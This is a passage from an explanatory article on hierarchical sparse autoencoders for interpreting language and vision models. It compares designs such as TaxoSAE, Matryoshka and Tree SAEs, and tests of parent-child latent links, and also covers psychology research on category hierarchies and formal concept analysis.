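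The upper levels could also classify animals that had no slot of their own. For 24 new animals, TaxoSAE identified the right class 63.9% of the time and correctly chose between vertebrate and invertebrate 76.1% of the time, compared with 26.0% and 56.8% for the best latents from the unsupervised SAEs. The lowest level has no "none of these" option, so it usually picked a related animal, such as *cow* for a pig. Half of the new animals were classified correctly at least 99% of the time, and a few others, including sparrows and owls, accounted for most of the errors.

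### Does the stack make swaps work?

Guo and colleagues also trained a flat SAE with labelled slots for all three levels side by side. On the biographical taxonomy, it identified concepts about as well as TaxoSAE did, so a flat dictionary can represent parents and children if it is trained with labels for them. But swaps between specific concepts succeeded only 5.5% of the time with the flat SAE, compared with 84.7% for TaxoSAE.

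This comparison favours TaxoSAE more than it seems to. The researchers edited only the slots at the level of the swap. In the flat SAE, a swap from *birth city* to *employer* left the parent slots on *place of birth* and *life places*, so the model received a contradictory vector. Anyone who has the taxonomy could edit the parents too, but the researchers didn't test this. TaxoSAE avoids the contradiction because its lowest SAE has no slots for parents.

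The upper SAEs can't account for the 84.7% either, since the model continues from the output of the lowest SAE alone. A baseline that combined TaxoSAE's lowest level with unsupervised upper levels also scored 84.7%. The stack does add an automatic update. After a swap between middle-level groups, the next SAE identified the new group every time, while the flat SAE's parent slots didn't change.

These results all come from very small models and from taxonomies with three levels and 18 specific concepts. Repeating the experiment on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, also a small model, gave success rates of 60.5% for specific swaps and 13.7% for middle-level ones. The results also depended heavily on the layer. On animals, accuracy at identifying middle-level concepts rose from 47.9% at the layer used to 91.2% one layer later. The biggest drawback is that someone has to write the taxonomy and label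 every training question before training starts.

### Is the hierarchy discovered, encouraged or imposed?

Every one of these designs imposes something, but they leave different amounts for training to discover.

| Design | What the designer imposes | What training finds | Stored parents per latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka | nested dictionary sizes | which concepts come early | none |
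| MP-SAE | one choice at a time | the directions | none |
| Gated sub-latents | two levels and the links | the concepts at both levels | one |
| Tree SAE | the number of layers and a gate | the concepts and part of the tree's shape | one |
| TaxoSAE | all named concepts and links | how to detect them | one |

Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs only encourage a hierarchy and don't store its links, so a person has to infer them afterwards, usually from which latents fire together, and can get them wrong. The gated designs do store links, but the architecture requires these links whether or not the model has corresponding relations. For example, a gated dictionary trained on random vectors would give every sub-latent a parent. TaxoSAE can't discover a hierarchy, but it can show how well a known one fits.

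The same division explains which designs can handle several parents. In a Matryoshka SAE or an MP-SAE, a *pet canary* latent can fire together with both *canary* and *pet*, because neither design stores links that would prevent it. Such cases seem to be common. In the Matryoshka work, some latents traced through ordinary dictionaries of increasing size matched several broader ones, and only the strongest match was kept so that the results could be drawn as a tree. The gated dictionaries and Tree SAE allow one parent per latent. TaxoSAE assumes a taxonomy with one parent per concept, and its alignment loss selects a single target at each level, so *canary* and *pet* couldn't both be selected if they were on the same level.

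None of the five designs targets part-whole relations. TaxoSAE uses is-a relations explicitly, and Cao and colleagues compare a child latent to a specialized class that inherits from a more general one. A part-whole pair, such as the Bay Area and Stanford, can still get into a gated dictionary, where it looks the same as an is-a pair. The gate would also be wrong for many parts. A *wing* latent under *bird* could fire on an aircraft only if the *bird* latent fired too, so either the *bird* latent would have to fire wrongly on the aircraft or the dictionary would have to learn a second *wing* latent elsewhere in the tree.

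## How to test whether a learned hierarchy is a real one

Researchers usually test a parent-child link between two latents by measuring activation coverage, the share of the child's inputs on which the supposed parent is also active. They accept the pair if this share is above some threshold. A *bird* latent that fires on every bird passes the test for *sparrow*, but latents that have nothing to do with sparrows can pass it too.

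### False parents

Cao and colleagues found an extreme case, a meaningless latent that fires on 20% of tokens. Its direction is close to the direction in which the activation vectors vary most.

We could exclude latents like this by limiting how often a parent may fire, but that wouldn't exclude their other example, a latent that fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Its children by coverage included a latent for "Monday", another narrow latent for time, and a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which had perfect coverage.

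The time latent fired only weakly on the political words, but coverage counts any activation above zero. Ignoring weak activations could rule out real parents, because absorption can also leave a true parent firing weakly on its children. Both examples come from Tree SAEs, but Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated pair with 98% coverage in a Matryoshka dictionary.

### Does the parent help to rebuild the child's concept?

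Their solution is to add a reconstruction condition. Let v be the direction of the child's concept in the activation vectors, and let d_p and d_c be the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, all of length 1. The reconstruction score is

score(p, c) = min(v·d_c, v·d_p)

so it is high only if both latents add something in the direction of the child's concept. To estimate v, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child latent fires from all others.

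In the bird example from the discussion of absorption, *bird* has the direction p, sparrows add an orthogonal refinement c, and the direction for the whole sparrow concept is (p + c)/√2. Three possible pairs compare as follows:

| Supposed parent and child | Coverage | Reconstruction score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *bird* and *sparrow*, faithful dictionary | 100% | 0.71 |
| *bird* and *sparrow*, absorbing dictionary | 0% | 0.71 |
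| dense latent orthogonal to both p and c, and *sparrow* | 100% | 0 |

Only the faithful pair passes both tests. Comparing the parent's direction with the child's wouldn't work, because they are orthogonal in the faithful dictionary. Pairs with perfect coverage in real dictionaries also had average cosines of only 0.04–0.06.

The new condition correctly rejected the political latent as a child of the time latent. It also rejected the dense latent as a parent. Cao and colleagues ranked all 24,576 latents by how well they matched the probes for the dense latent's ten best-covered children, and the dense latent itself came only within the top 20,000.

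The reconstruction score isn't enough by itself either. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" slightly better than the time latent did. Without the coverage requirement, the prefix latent would have been the better candidate for the parent.

The method can fail because the probe may not find the whole concept. In the bird example, a probe that leaves the widest possible gap between sparrows and everything else points along c alone, because other birds also have p. The true parent therefore scores 0. If the probe points from the average of all other inputs to the average sparrow, the true parent scores 0.62. The study's probes probably behaved more like the second kind, since the two real children of the time latent had high scores.

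To compare dictionary types, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary, collected their supposed children, and trained a probe for each child. A parent-child pair failed unless both latents were among the five in the dictionary that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had a much lower error rate than TopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAE dictionaries. Within Tree SAEs, the stored links were only slightly more accurate than links found from co-activation. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the latents a Tree SAE learns rather than from storing the links between them.

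This comparison favours Tree SAEs because their loss is designed to raise the reconstruction score. The top-five rule can also reject correct pairs. If the probe for sparrows closely matches the latents for several similar species, those latents could push *bird* out of the top five, and *animal* is even more likely to be left out.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues draw up a longer list of requirements, based partly on older work on taxonomies. They test it on images, so the measures below refer to images.

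| Level | Requirement | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | A latent has a meaning people can understand | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Structure | A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Structure | Siblings belong together | Similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| Co-activation | An active child implies an active parent | Activation coverage |
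| Co-activation | The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of inputs where this holds, when both are active |
| Co-activation | A parent usually appears with a child | Share of the parent's inputs with at least one active child |
| Co-activation | Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The measure of similarity in the first two rows is

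m(f) = Σ a(x)a(y)·sim(x, y) / Σ a(x)a(y)

where the sums run over pairs of images x and y, a(x) is the strength of latent f on image x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sim is the cosine similarity of the images' embeddings (the vectors a vision model computes for them). Sparrows look more alike than birds in general, so *sparrow* should have a higher m than *bird*. Grandien and colleagues count a child as more specific whenever m(child) > m(parent).

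They tested this rule on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using class membership instead of a latent's strength. The rule gave the right order for 94% of the links. This is good evidence that it works for ordinary object categories, but a property shared by similar-looking images isn't always specific. For example, photographs of objects on plain white backgrounds may have very similar embeddings, although "has a white background" is a general property.

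The requirement that the parent be at least as strong as the child is also questionable. In the additive toy dictionary, a sparrow meets it with strengths of 3 for *animal*, 2 for *bird* and 1 for *sparrow*. If the model encoded the same sparrow as (3, 1, 2), a perfectly faithful dictionary would fail the test, because *sparrow* would be stronger than *bird*. Grandien and colleagues don't expect the rule to hold on every input. For example, an image can show an egg clearly but leave it unclear whether a chicken laid it. The rank correlation avoids part of this problem because it doesn't compare the two latents' absolute strengths.

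None of the seven measures distinguishes kinds from parts, and neither do Cao and colleagues' two conditions.

### Six kinds of dictionary compared

Grandien and colleagues applied these measures to an ordinary TopK dictionary and five designs that impose some structure. Two were Matryoshka SAEs, one with nested dictionary sizes and the other with the nested sparsity levels from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. The others were an MP-SAE, a dictionary with gated sub-latents, and an EWG-SAE, which divides latents into fixed groups with different sparsity penalties. They trained dictionaries of about 6,100 latents each on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and on patch vectors from Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that processes images and text.

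Only the gated design stores its parent-child links. For the others, the researchers built a graph from 500,000 images (50,000 for Gemma-4), linking a parent to a child if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, weighted by how strongly the child was active on each. They removed small isolated groups and latents with very many children, which tend to be dense and meaningless. They also removed shortcuts, such as a direct link from *animal* to *sparrow* when *animal* already led to *bird* and *bird* to *sparrow*.

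For CLIP, the graphs looked like this on average over three training runs:

| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at the third level or deeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Gated sub-latents | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

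The TopK result is encouraging for flat dictionaries. About a third of the latents appeared in the graph, and the children were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But a parent was often active without any of its children, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes mostly learned general latents, and its children were no more specific than their parents, even though the design greatly reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A parent and child can reliably fire together because both are broad, and then there is little hierarchy between them.

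Nesting the sparsity levels produced the only graph with many latents below its second level, and the parents in that graph were active with their children more often. The same design rewarded absorption in the earlier sparrow example, where the sparsity levels were one and two active latents. Here the sparsity levels ranged from 64 active latents to all 6,144, so the looser ones put little pressure on a parent to turn off, which may explain the difference.

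However, specificity rose clearly between the first and second levels but hardly at all below that, and many of the deeper latents were near-duplicates. For about 1,700 latents on CLIP, more than half of the inputs that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both.

The gated dictionary had excellent coverage by design but almost no meaningful hierarchy. Its child features were barely more coherent than random sets of images, and usually less specific than their parents. For example, one parent feature represented kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most strongly activated one of its children had no recognisable theme.

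*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* introduced the gated design and reports that it can learn a semantic hierarchy from a language model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the vision result. Grandien and colleagues used 361 parents with 16 sub-latents each, while the original work had versions with about 16,000 parents. Because 32 parents were active on every image, each of the 361 fired on about 9% of images on average, so the parents had to be broad. Still, the vision result shows that a gate can guarantee perfect coverage without producing sensible children.

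The MP-SAE had the best reconstruction on CLIP, leaving about 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for TopK, but its graph was empty. Grandien and colleagues suggest that choosing latents one at a time prevents similar latents from firing together. Matching pursuit can activate *animal*, *bird* and *sparrow* together, as it does in the toy model, but the trained dictionary evidently didn't learn many directions that work this way. When they linked latents by a similarity measure instead of coverage, they got a graph of 504 latents, but the children were more specific than their parents in only 3% of links, and the parents were active on only 12% of their children's inputs.

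The main patterns were similar for DINOv2 and Gemma-4, although the DINOv2 graphs were smaller and the MP-SAE on Gemma-4 produced a single parent with its children in two of the three runs. The researchers conclude that training the SAEs causes most of the difficulty, rather than the vision models. The ranking of the dictionaries stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the 90% threshold.

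But requiring 90% coverage guarantees that every link in the graph has little hard absorption, the kind Chanin and colleagues described, in which the parent latent turns off. If a *bird* latent fails to fire on a fifth of sparrows, the graph has no link from it to *sparrow*, so high coverage within these graphs is not evidence that a dictionary avoids absorption. The study also used only visual data, since even the Gemma-4 vectors came from image patches, so the ranking may be different for text.

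In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, a *bird* latent had various kinds of birds below it, but also angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. Below *chicken* were roosters and hens, which are kinds of chicken, and eggs, which aren't. Another latent grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which are connected by the word "pool". This link would be wrong in a taxonomy of things, but it may accurately reflect how CLIP groups images, because CLIP learned from captions.

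### Soft absorption

A parent latent can pass the coverage test and still show soft absorption, in which it stays active but fires more weakly as its child fires more strongly.

The earlier model of absorption shows how this can happen. In that model, the parent latent's encoder was p − δc, where δ is the degree of absorption. If an input contains the parent feature with strength 1 and the child's refinement with strength s, the parent latent fires at 1 − δs. With δ = 0.4, it fires at 0.8 when s is 0.5, at 0.6 when s is 1, and at 0.2 when s is 2. Coverage is 100% in all three cases. Once s reaches 2.5, the parent latent turns off and the absorption becomes hard.

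Grandien and colleagues found signs of soft absorption in every type of dictionary they had a graph for. The average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive, but in each dictionary it was negative for a substantial number of groups. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but left the soft form. Gating didn't remove it either, because a gate only requires the parent to be active and doesn't control how strongly it fires. In the deeper graphs, soft absorption showed no clear trend from one level to the next.

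A negative correlation doesn't prove that the SAE caused the effect. A close-up of an egg may contain strong evidence for *egg* and little for *chicken*, and a faithful SAE would reproduce that pattern. A linear probe for the parent can separate the two explanations. If the probe's score stays high while the parent latent weakens, the loss comes from the SAE.

Soft absorption can make a latent's strength an unreliable measure of how much of a concept is present. For example, the *bird* latent might fire most weakly on the inputs where the model has the clearest evidence of a sparrow. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent strengths could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent strengths.

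### Comparing latents with a known taxonomy

Another approach is to start from a taxonomy that people have already written. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for DINOv2. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, so every set of classes has a lowest common parent concept, which is the narrowest one that includes them all. For each latent, they computed

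ontological coverage = (classes on which the latent fires) / (classes under their lowest common parent concept)

Ontological coverage compares a latent with WordNet, while activation coverage compares it with another latent. If a latent fires on all the classes of birds and nothing else, its ontological coverage is 1. The number of steps up the tree to the common parent concept was also measured, to show how general the latent might be.

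A separate SAE with 12,288 latents was trained on each of an image model's 40 layers, using the vector that summarises the whole image. In the early layers this vector contained almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. One fired on seven bird species out of the 59 classes under their common parent, a coverage of 0.119. By layer 36, ninety latents fired on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1, meaning that each fired on every class under the common parent. Their concepts included sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

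An ordinary SAE can learn latents that exactly match a parent concept as WordNet defines it, but only 90 of 12,288 latents did, less than 1%. Some of the concepts are small. *Whale*, for example, includes only two ImageNet classes, orcas and grey whales. Animals in the same category also tend to look alike, so a latent that responds to appearance could get a perfect score without the model encoding any taxonomy. The separate latents for whales and sharks are more convincing, because those animals have similar shapes and surroundings.

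The score can be misleadingly low or high. If a latent fired on all 59 bird classes and on airliners, the lowest common parent of those classes would include most of ImageNet, and the latent's coverage would fall from 1 to about 0.06. A latent that fires on a single class always scores 1, so only the scores of the 90 latents that fire on several classes are evidence of a hierarchy.

Olson and colleagues tested individual latents against the taxonomy, but not the links between latents. A latent that fires on both orcas and grey whales correctly represents *whale*, but their score doesn't measure whether the dictionary also has a latent for orcas, or whether the two latents fire together.

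## What research on human categories says about the hierarchy to look for

Tests of learned hierarchies usually assume that when a child feature is active, its parent is too. They also apply the same standard to every link, from *sparrow* to *bird* as from *bird* to *animal*. Both assumptions suit a strict taxonomy such as WordNet, but they fit human concepts less well, and human concepts shape the text that language models learn from.

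### A tree in memory

In 1969, the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that human memory stores concepts in something like a tree. As Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic describe the proposal in *Semantic Memory Redux*, each concept has an "is-a" link to a more general one, and memory stores each property only at the highest level where it applies. "Breathes" is stored with *animal*, so to work out that a sparrow breathes, a person has to go from *sparrow* to *bird* to *animal*. People should therefore take longer to confirm that a sparrow is an animal than that it is a bird.

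Collins and Quillian found this distance effect, but later studies often didn't. Those studies found that response times also depend on typicality, or how good an example something is of its category. People are slower to classify atypical birds like penguins than typical ones like robins. The tree doesn't predict this difference, because both are one link below *bird*. A rival theory does, because it assumes that people compare the features of the two concepts, and a robin shares more features with birds in general than a penguin does.

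Some things are so atypical of a category that people can't decide whether they belong to it. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked 30 students to judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two separate sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't, but they disagreed about cases like bookends and often changed their own answers about them between sessions.

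Familiarity with real words makes these theories hard to test, so Murphy and colleagues taught people new hierarchies. In three of four experiments, which included nested categories of artificial bugs, response times didn't vary with distance in the hierarchy as the theories predict. They did so only when people memorised a hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. The researchers conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason along its links, but avoid doing so when they can.

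### The basic level

The levels of a taxonomy aren't equally important to people. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, ran 12 experiments on what they called the basic level, the level at which people name things first and fastest. In the first experiment, they asked 200 students to list attributes of things at three levels of nine taxonomies. Seven judges corrected the lists. The table shows the average number of attributes that applied to each category.

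| Taxonomy | General | Middle | Specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Pieces of furniture have almost no attributes in common, while chairs share many and kitchen chairs only slightly more, so *chair* is the basic level. The researchers had expected *sparrow* to be basic too, but birds in general already shared most of the attributes that sparrows share. For the students they tested, *bird* was therefore the basic level and *sparrow* was a more specific kind.

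Other experiments pointed to the same levels:

- **Naming:** When students named 54 pictures, about 530 of every 540 answers were basic-level names. Further tests showed that students usually knew the more general and more specific names as well.
- **Speed:** Students confirmed that a picture matched a basic-level name in 535 milliseconds on average, compared with 591 for a general name and 659 for a specific one.
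- **Shape:** From the averaged outline of two objects of the same basic kind, such as two chairs, students named the kind correctly 78% of the time. When an outline averaged two different kinds of furniture, clothing, vehicle or animal, they identified the general category no better than chance unless they could still recognise one of the objects.
- **Children:** Three-year-olds could pick out two pictures of the same basic kind 99% of the time, but two different members of a general category only 55% of the time.

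The basic level also depends on what a person knows. One participant, a former aircraft mechanic, listed many more attributes of aircraft than the other students and described different movements for working on different types. Rosch and colleagues suggest that a taxonomy can have two basic levels for an expert and one for everyone else. One mechanic is little evidence, but the example shows why the most useful level for a language model may differ from the most useful level for an undergraduate.

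### Why a middle level wins

Category utility measures how much knowing that something belongs to a category helps people predict its features. It predicts which level will be basic. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985) proposed the measure, and *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) developed it further.

Suppose a feature f occurs with probability P(f), and someone guesses that it is present with the same probability. They correctly guess that it is present with probability P(f)². If they know that the thing belongs to category c, this becomes P(f | c)². Category utility adds up the improvement over all features and multiplies it by how common the category is:

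CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

For example, suppose a population has equal numbers of sparrows, eagles, trout and salmon. All four move. The birds have feathers, wings and beaks, the fish have fins, scales and gills, and each species has one distinctive mark. For *bird*, each of the three bird features contributes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each fish feature contributes −0.25. The two bird marks contribute 0.1875 each and the two fish marks −0.0625 each, so the sum is 1.75.

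| Category | P(c) | Sum over features | Category utility | Utility after adding stones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| bird | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| sparrow | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

*Sparrow* allows better predictions than *bird*, but it applies half as often. *Animal* applies to everything in this population, so it gives no new information. The last column shows the utilities when half of the population is stones with none of these features. *Animal* then has the highest utility, because it separates the animals from the stones.

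Corter and Gluck found the same sensitivity in real data when they applied the measure to attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. For fruit, the average utility was 0 at the general level, 1.13 at the basic level and 0.69 at the specific level. Across the three taxonomies, the basic level scored highest in all nine comparisons, but in only five of the nine after they added an invented contrasting category to each taxonomy.

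The measure still did better than simpler measures. The probability of the category given a feature always favours the most general category, since anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. The probability of a feature given the category tends to favour the most specific one. The product of the two favoured the general level in most of the nine comparisons.

Gluck and Corter also tested category utility on three artificial hierarchies from an earlier experiment. People were fastest at the general level in one, the middle level in another and the most specific level in the third, so the basic level is not a fixed number of steps from the top of a tree. One version of the measure predicted the order of response times in all three hierarchies, and the other got one tie wrong.

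Category utility is closely related to the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders minimise. Suppose we reconstruct each animal's features as the average for its category. Using separate averages for birds and fish, instead of one for all animals, reduces the squared error by 1.75, the sum of the two categories' utilities. Using a separate average for each of four species reduces it by 2.25, the sum of their utilities. The division into species has the lower error, but the reduction per category is only 0.56, compared with 0.88 for birds and fish. This favours learning *bird* in a small dictionary, while a larger one tends to split it into species.

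### Parts make the basic level distinctive

Part-whole relations may help explain why the basic level stands out. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, divided the attributes in such lists into parts, such as handles and legs, and everything else. For objects, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the specific level. For plants and animals, the figures were 40%, 52% and 38%.

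Members of a basic-level category share many parts. Chairs usually have legs, seats and backs, while furniture in general has no common set of parts. Tversky and Hemenway also found that basic-level categories differ from one another mainly in their parts. At the specific level, people more often described parts with an adjective, such as "red petals". Tversky and Hemenway suggest that parts matter because they determine both an object's shape and how people use it. A handle, for example, contributes to an object's shape and gives people a place to hold it.

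Corter, Gluck and Bower ask whether the basic level comes from the kind of features, such as parts, or from how features are distributed. Results from the three artificial hierarchies support distribution, because the level at which people categorised fastest changed with how the drawings shared features. In the real world, though, parts may be the features whose distribution produces a basic level.

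The two hierarchies are therefore connected, even though they support different inferences. A person can recognise a bird by its wings and beak, and can infer that something has wings from knowing it is a bird. A *bird* latent might likewise depend on evidence of several parts. It would then often fire with the latents for those parts, making it even harder to tell kinds from parts by counting co-activations. If such a latent doesn't fire on a bird whose wings and beak are hidden, the cause may be the missing evidence rather than absorption by a latent for the species.

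### Car seats are chairs, but not furniture

People don't always treat category membership as transitive. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) found that 10 of 20 students agreed that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. Eight accepted all three statements, and the other two said that a car seat isn't a chair.

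Across the experiment's five groups of objects, 22% of the relevant sets of answers broke the chain in this way. In a second experiment with eight general categories, 21% did. These figures don't measure how common the effect is in everyday life, because Hampton chose about a quarter of the objects to produce it. The rate varied from 2% for one kind of tool to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils.

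In one of the clearest cases, 17 students agreed that birds are pets, and all 17 said that a vulture is a bird but not a pet. They evidently took "birds are pets" to mean that birds are typically pets, or perhaps that some are. Hampton argues that people usually read an unqualified category statement as "typically" rather than "all". Seeing the counterexamples didn't make the students less confident in the general statements.

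Some cases may depend on words with more than one meaning. For example, a rocky ledge might be a "shelf" only metaphorically. If so, the students who didn't break the chain should have rejected the ledge both as a shelf and as furniture. For the 44 objects that divided opinion, Hampton found 230 answers that rejected the object in both categories and 232 that accepted it in both. He concludes that ambiguity and metaphor can explain no more than half of these objects.

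Overlapping features offer a better explanation. Suppose *furniture* involves having legs and being found in homes, and *chair* involves both of those plus having a back and being for sitting on. *Car seat* involves only the back and the sitting, so it shares two features with *chair* but none with *furniture*. A *furniture* latent that detects legs and homes would fire on most chairs and miss car seats, even if there were no *car seat* latent to absorb it.

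People also fail to apply inheritance when they reason about new facts. In *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, Steven Sloman (1998) asked people to judge arguments that if every member of a general category has a property, so does every member of a narrower one. The conclusion is certain if the narrower category belongs to the general one, but people found such arguments more convincing when the two categories were more similar. By this pattern, a fact about all birds would convince people more that the same is true of sparrows than that it is true of penguins.

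### Strict classes and graded judgements

The categories themselves could still have strict boundaries despite these results. A penguin is an unusual bird, but it is fully a bird. The number 7 may come to mind as an odd number sooner than 5,731 does, but they are equally odd. On this view, the experiments measure how people recognise members and recall facts. Hampton (1998) makes a related distinction between the average person's concepts of fish and birds and the concepts that biology defines.

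I think this reply works for birds but not for furniture. Biologists can settle whether a penguin is a bird, but no one has similar authority over whether bookends are furniture. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh also found that people's categorization was no more all-or-none in a technical context than in a practical one.

The right standard for a dictionary depends on what it is used for. If someone wants to find every text about birds, a latent that misses penguins is inadequate, whatever the reason. If they want to know whether the dictionary represents the model accurately, they first need to know whether the model itself treats penguins as birds, because a faithful latent should also reproduce the model's exceptions.

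### What networks learn first, and what they name

Neural networks can learn a hierarchy without storing its links. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) describe a network that learns to produce the names and properties of objects. The network has no unit for the concept *canary* and no links between categories, as Murphy and colleagues point out. The hierarchy is implicit in the similarities between the network's internal patterns, which also produce typicality effects.

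In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explain why deep neural networks learn broad distinctions first. They analyse linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. If training starts from small weights, the network learns each independent pattern in the data after a time roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the pattern's strength.

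A small example shows why the broad patterns are stronger. A network learns about sparrows, trout, oaks and roses. All four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.7, because it involves several properties and all four items. The one between sparrows and trout has a strength of 1, so the network takes roughly 1.7 times as long to learn it.

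This order differs from the order in which people name things. A network learns *animal* before *bird* in training, while people usually say "bird" first. Both can be true because a network can learn a general distinction early and still use more specific names later. Neither order shows which latents an SAE trained on the finished network will learn.

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested how two small vision-language models name what an image shows. They used 50 images from each of 565 categories. The creators of the image collection had chosen these categories as basic, partly by how often people use the words. The prompt asked the models to describe the main subject "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level name for 60% of the images and Molmo for 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the rates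 fell to 54% and 49%. Both models also used the basic-level name slightly more often for living things than for other objects.

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models share the human preference for the basic level, but their evidence is weaker than that because the test only checked whether an answer contained the expected word. An answer without that word could have used a synonym or named something else in the picture, rather than giving a more general or more specific name. The expert prompt also made the models name a profession first, in answers of at most 30 tokens, so some may have ended before naming the object. Even a clear preference in naming wouldn't show that *bird* has a special place among the model's internal features.

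### Exceptions that aren't absorption

Low activation coverage can come from a graded category as well as from a faulty dictionary. Suppose a *furniture* latent fires on 90% of the inputs that activate a *chair* latent. If the other 10% are about dining chairs, absorption is a plausible explanation. If they are about car seats and ski lifts, the latent may match the boundary of *furniture* that the model and many people use.

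Comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same model would help to separate the two explanations. Exceptions caused by absorption should change with dictionary size, while exceptions that come from the model's own concept should stay roughly the same. A linear probe can also help, as it does with soft absorption, if it is trained only on clear cases of furniture, such as tables and beds. The first-letter task avoids the ambiguity because its categories are strict.

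Pieces of furniture share so few attributes that a model may have only a weak general feature for furniture, or none. A missing link from *chair* to *furniture* is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a missing link from *sparrow* to *bird*. A single coverage threshold for the whole hierarchy does not account for this difference.

Human categories don't always form a tree, either. The taxonomies that Rosch and colleagues used look like trees partly because they left out general categories that cut across many others, such as food, and kept only objects for which all five judges named the same single parent. Without this selection, more categories would have several parents, as *pet canary* does.

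## Recovering a hierarchy with formal concept analysis

Formal concept analysis is a mathematical method for turning a table of objects and attributes into a hierarchy of concepts, each of which can have several parents. Rudolf Wille introduced it in *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (1982, reprinted 2009), where he aimed to make lattice theory more useful by interpreting it as concretely as possible. He and Bernhard Ganter later wrote the standard textbook. For a feature dictionary, the table can list which latents fire on which inputs, so nobody has to specify the hierarchy in advance.

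### From a table to a lattice

The starting point is a formal context, a table with a row for every object, a column for every attribute, and a tick wherever an object has an attribute. This one describes four animals:

| | Feathers | Flies | Eggs | Swims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Penguin | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Bat | | ✓ | | |
| Salmon | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Two derivation maps lead back and forth between rows and columns. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, write both with a prime. For a set of objects A and a set of attributes B,

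A′ = all attributes that every object in A has

B′ = all objects that have every attribute in B

A formal concept is a pair (A, B) in which A′ = B and B′ = A. Sparrows and penguins share feathers and eggs, and no other animal in the table has both, so {sparrow, penguin} and {feathers, eggs} form a concept. Sparrows and salmon don't form one by themselves, because the only attribute they share is eggs, and penguins lay eggs too. If we ignore the order of the table's rows and columns, a formal concept is a block of ticks that no other row or column can extend.

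This table has eight formal concepts:

| Objects | Attributes they all have | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all four | none | animals |
| sparrow, penguin, salmon | eggs | egg-layers |
| sparrow, penguin | feathers, eggs | birds |
| sparrow, bat | flies | flyers |
| penguin, salmon | eggs, swims | swimming egg-layers |
| sparrow | feathers, flies, eggs | sparrows |
| penguin | feathers, eggs, swims | penguins |
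| none | all four | (empty) |

The descriptions are my own reading of the concepts, since the method doesn't supply any. The method produces *bird* as a concept even though nobody put it in the table.

One concept is more general than another, or above it, if its set of objects includes the other's. *Sparrow* has two parents, *birds* and *flyers*, and neither of those is above the other. Under this ordering, the concepts form a concept lattice, which means that any two have a meet and a join. The meet is the most general concept below both, and it contains the objects they share, so the meet of *birds* and *flyers* is *sparrow*. The join is the most specific concept above both, and it contains every object that has all the attributes they share. *Flyers* and *penguin* share no attributes, so their join contains all four animals, including salmon, which is in neither.

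An attribute implication holds when every object with certain attributes also has another. In this table, feathers implies eggs, and so does swimming. These implications are only about the four animals in the table, and adding a whale would make the second one false. If the attributes are latents, an implication from one latent to another is the same as activation coverage of 100%.

### One missing tick

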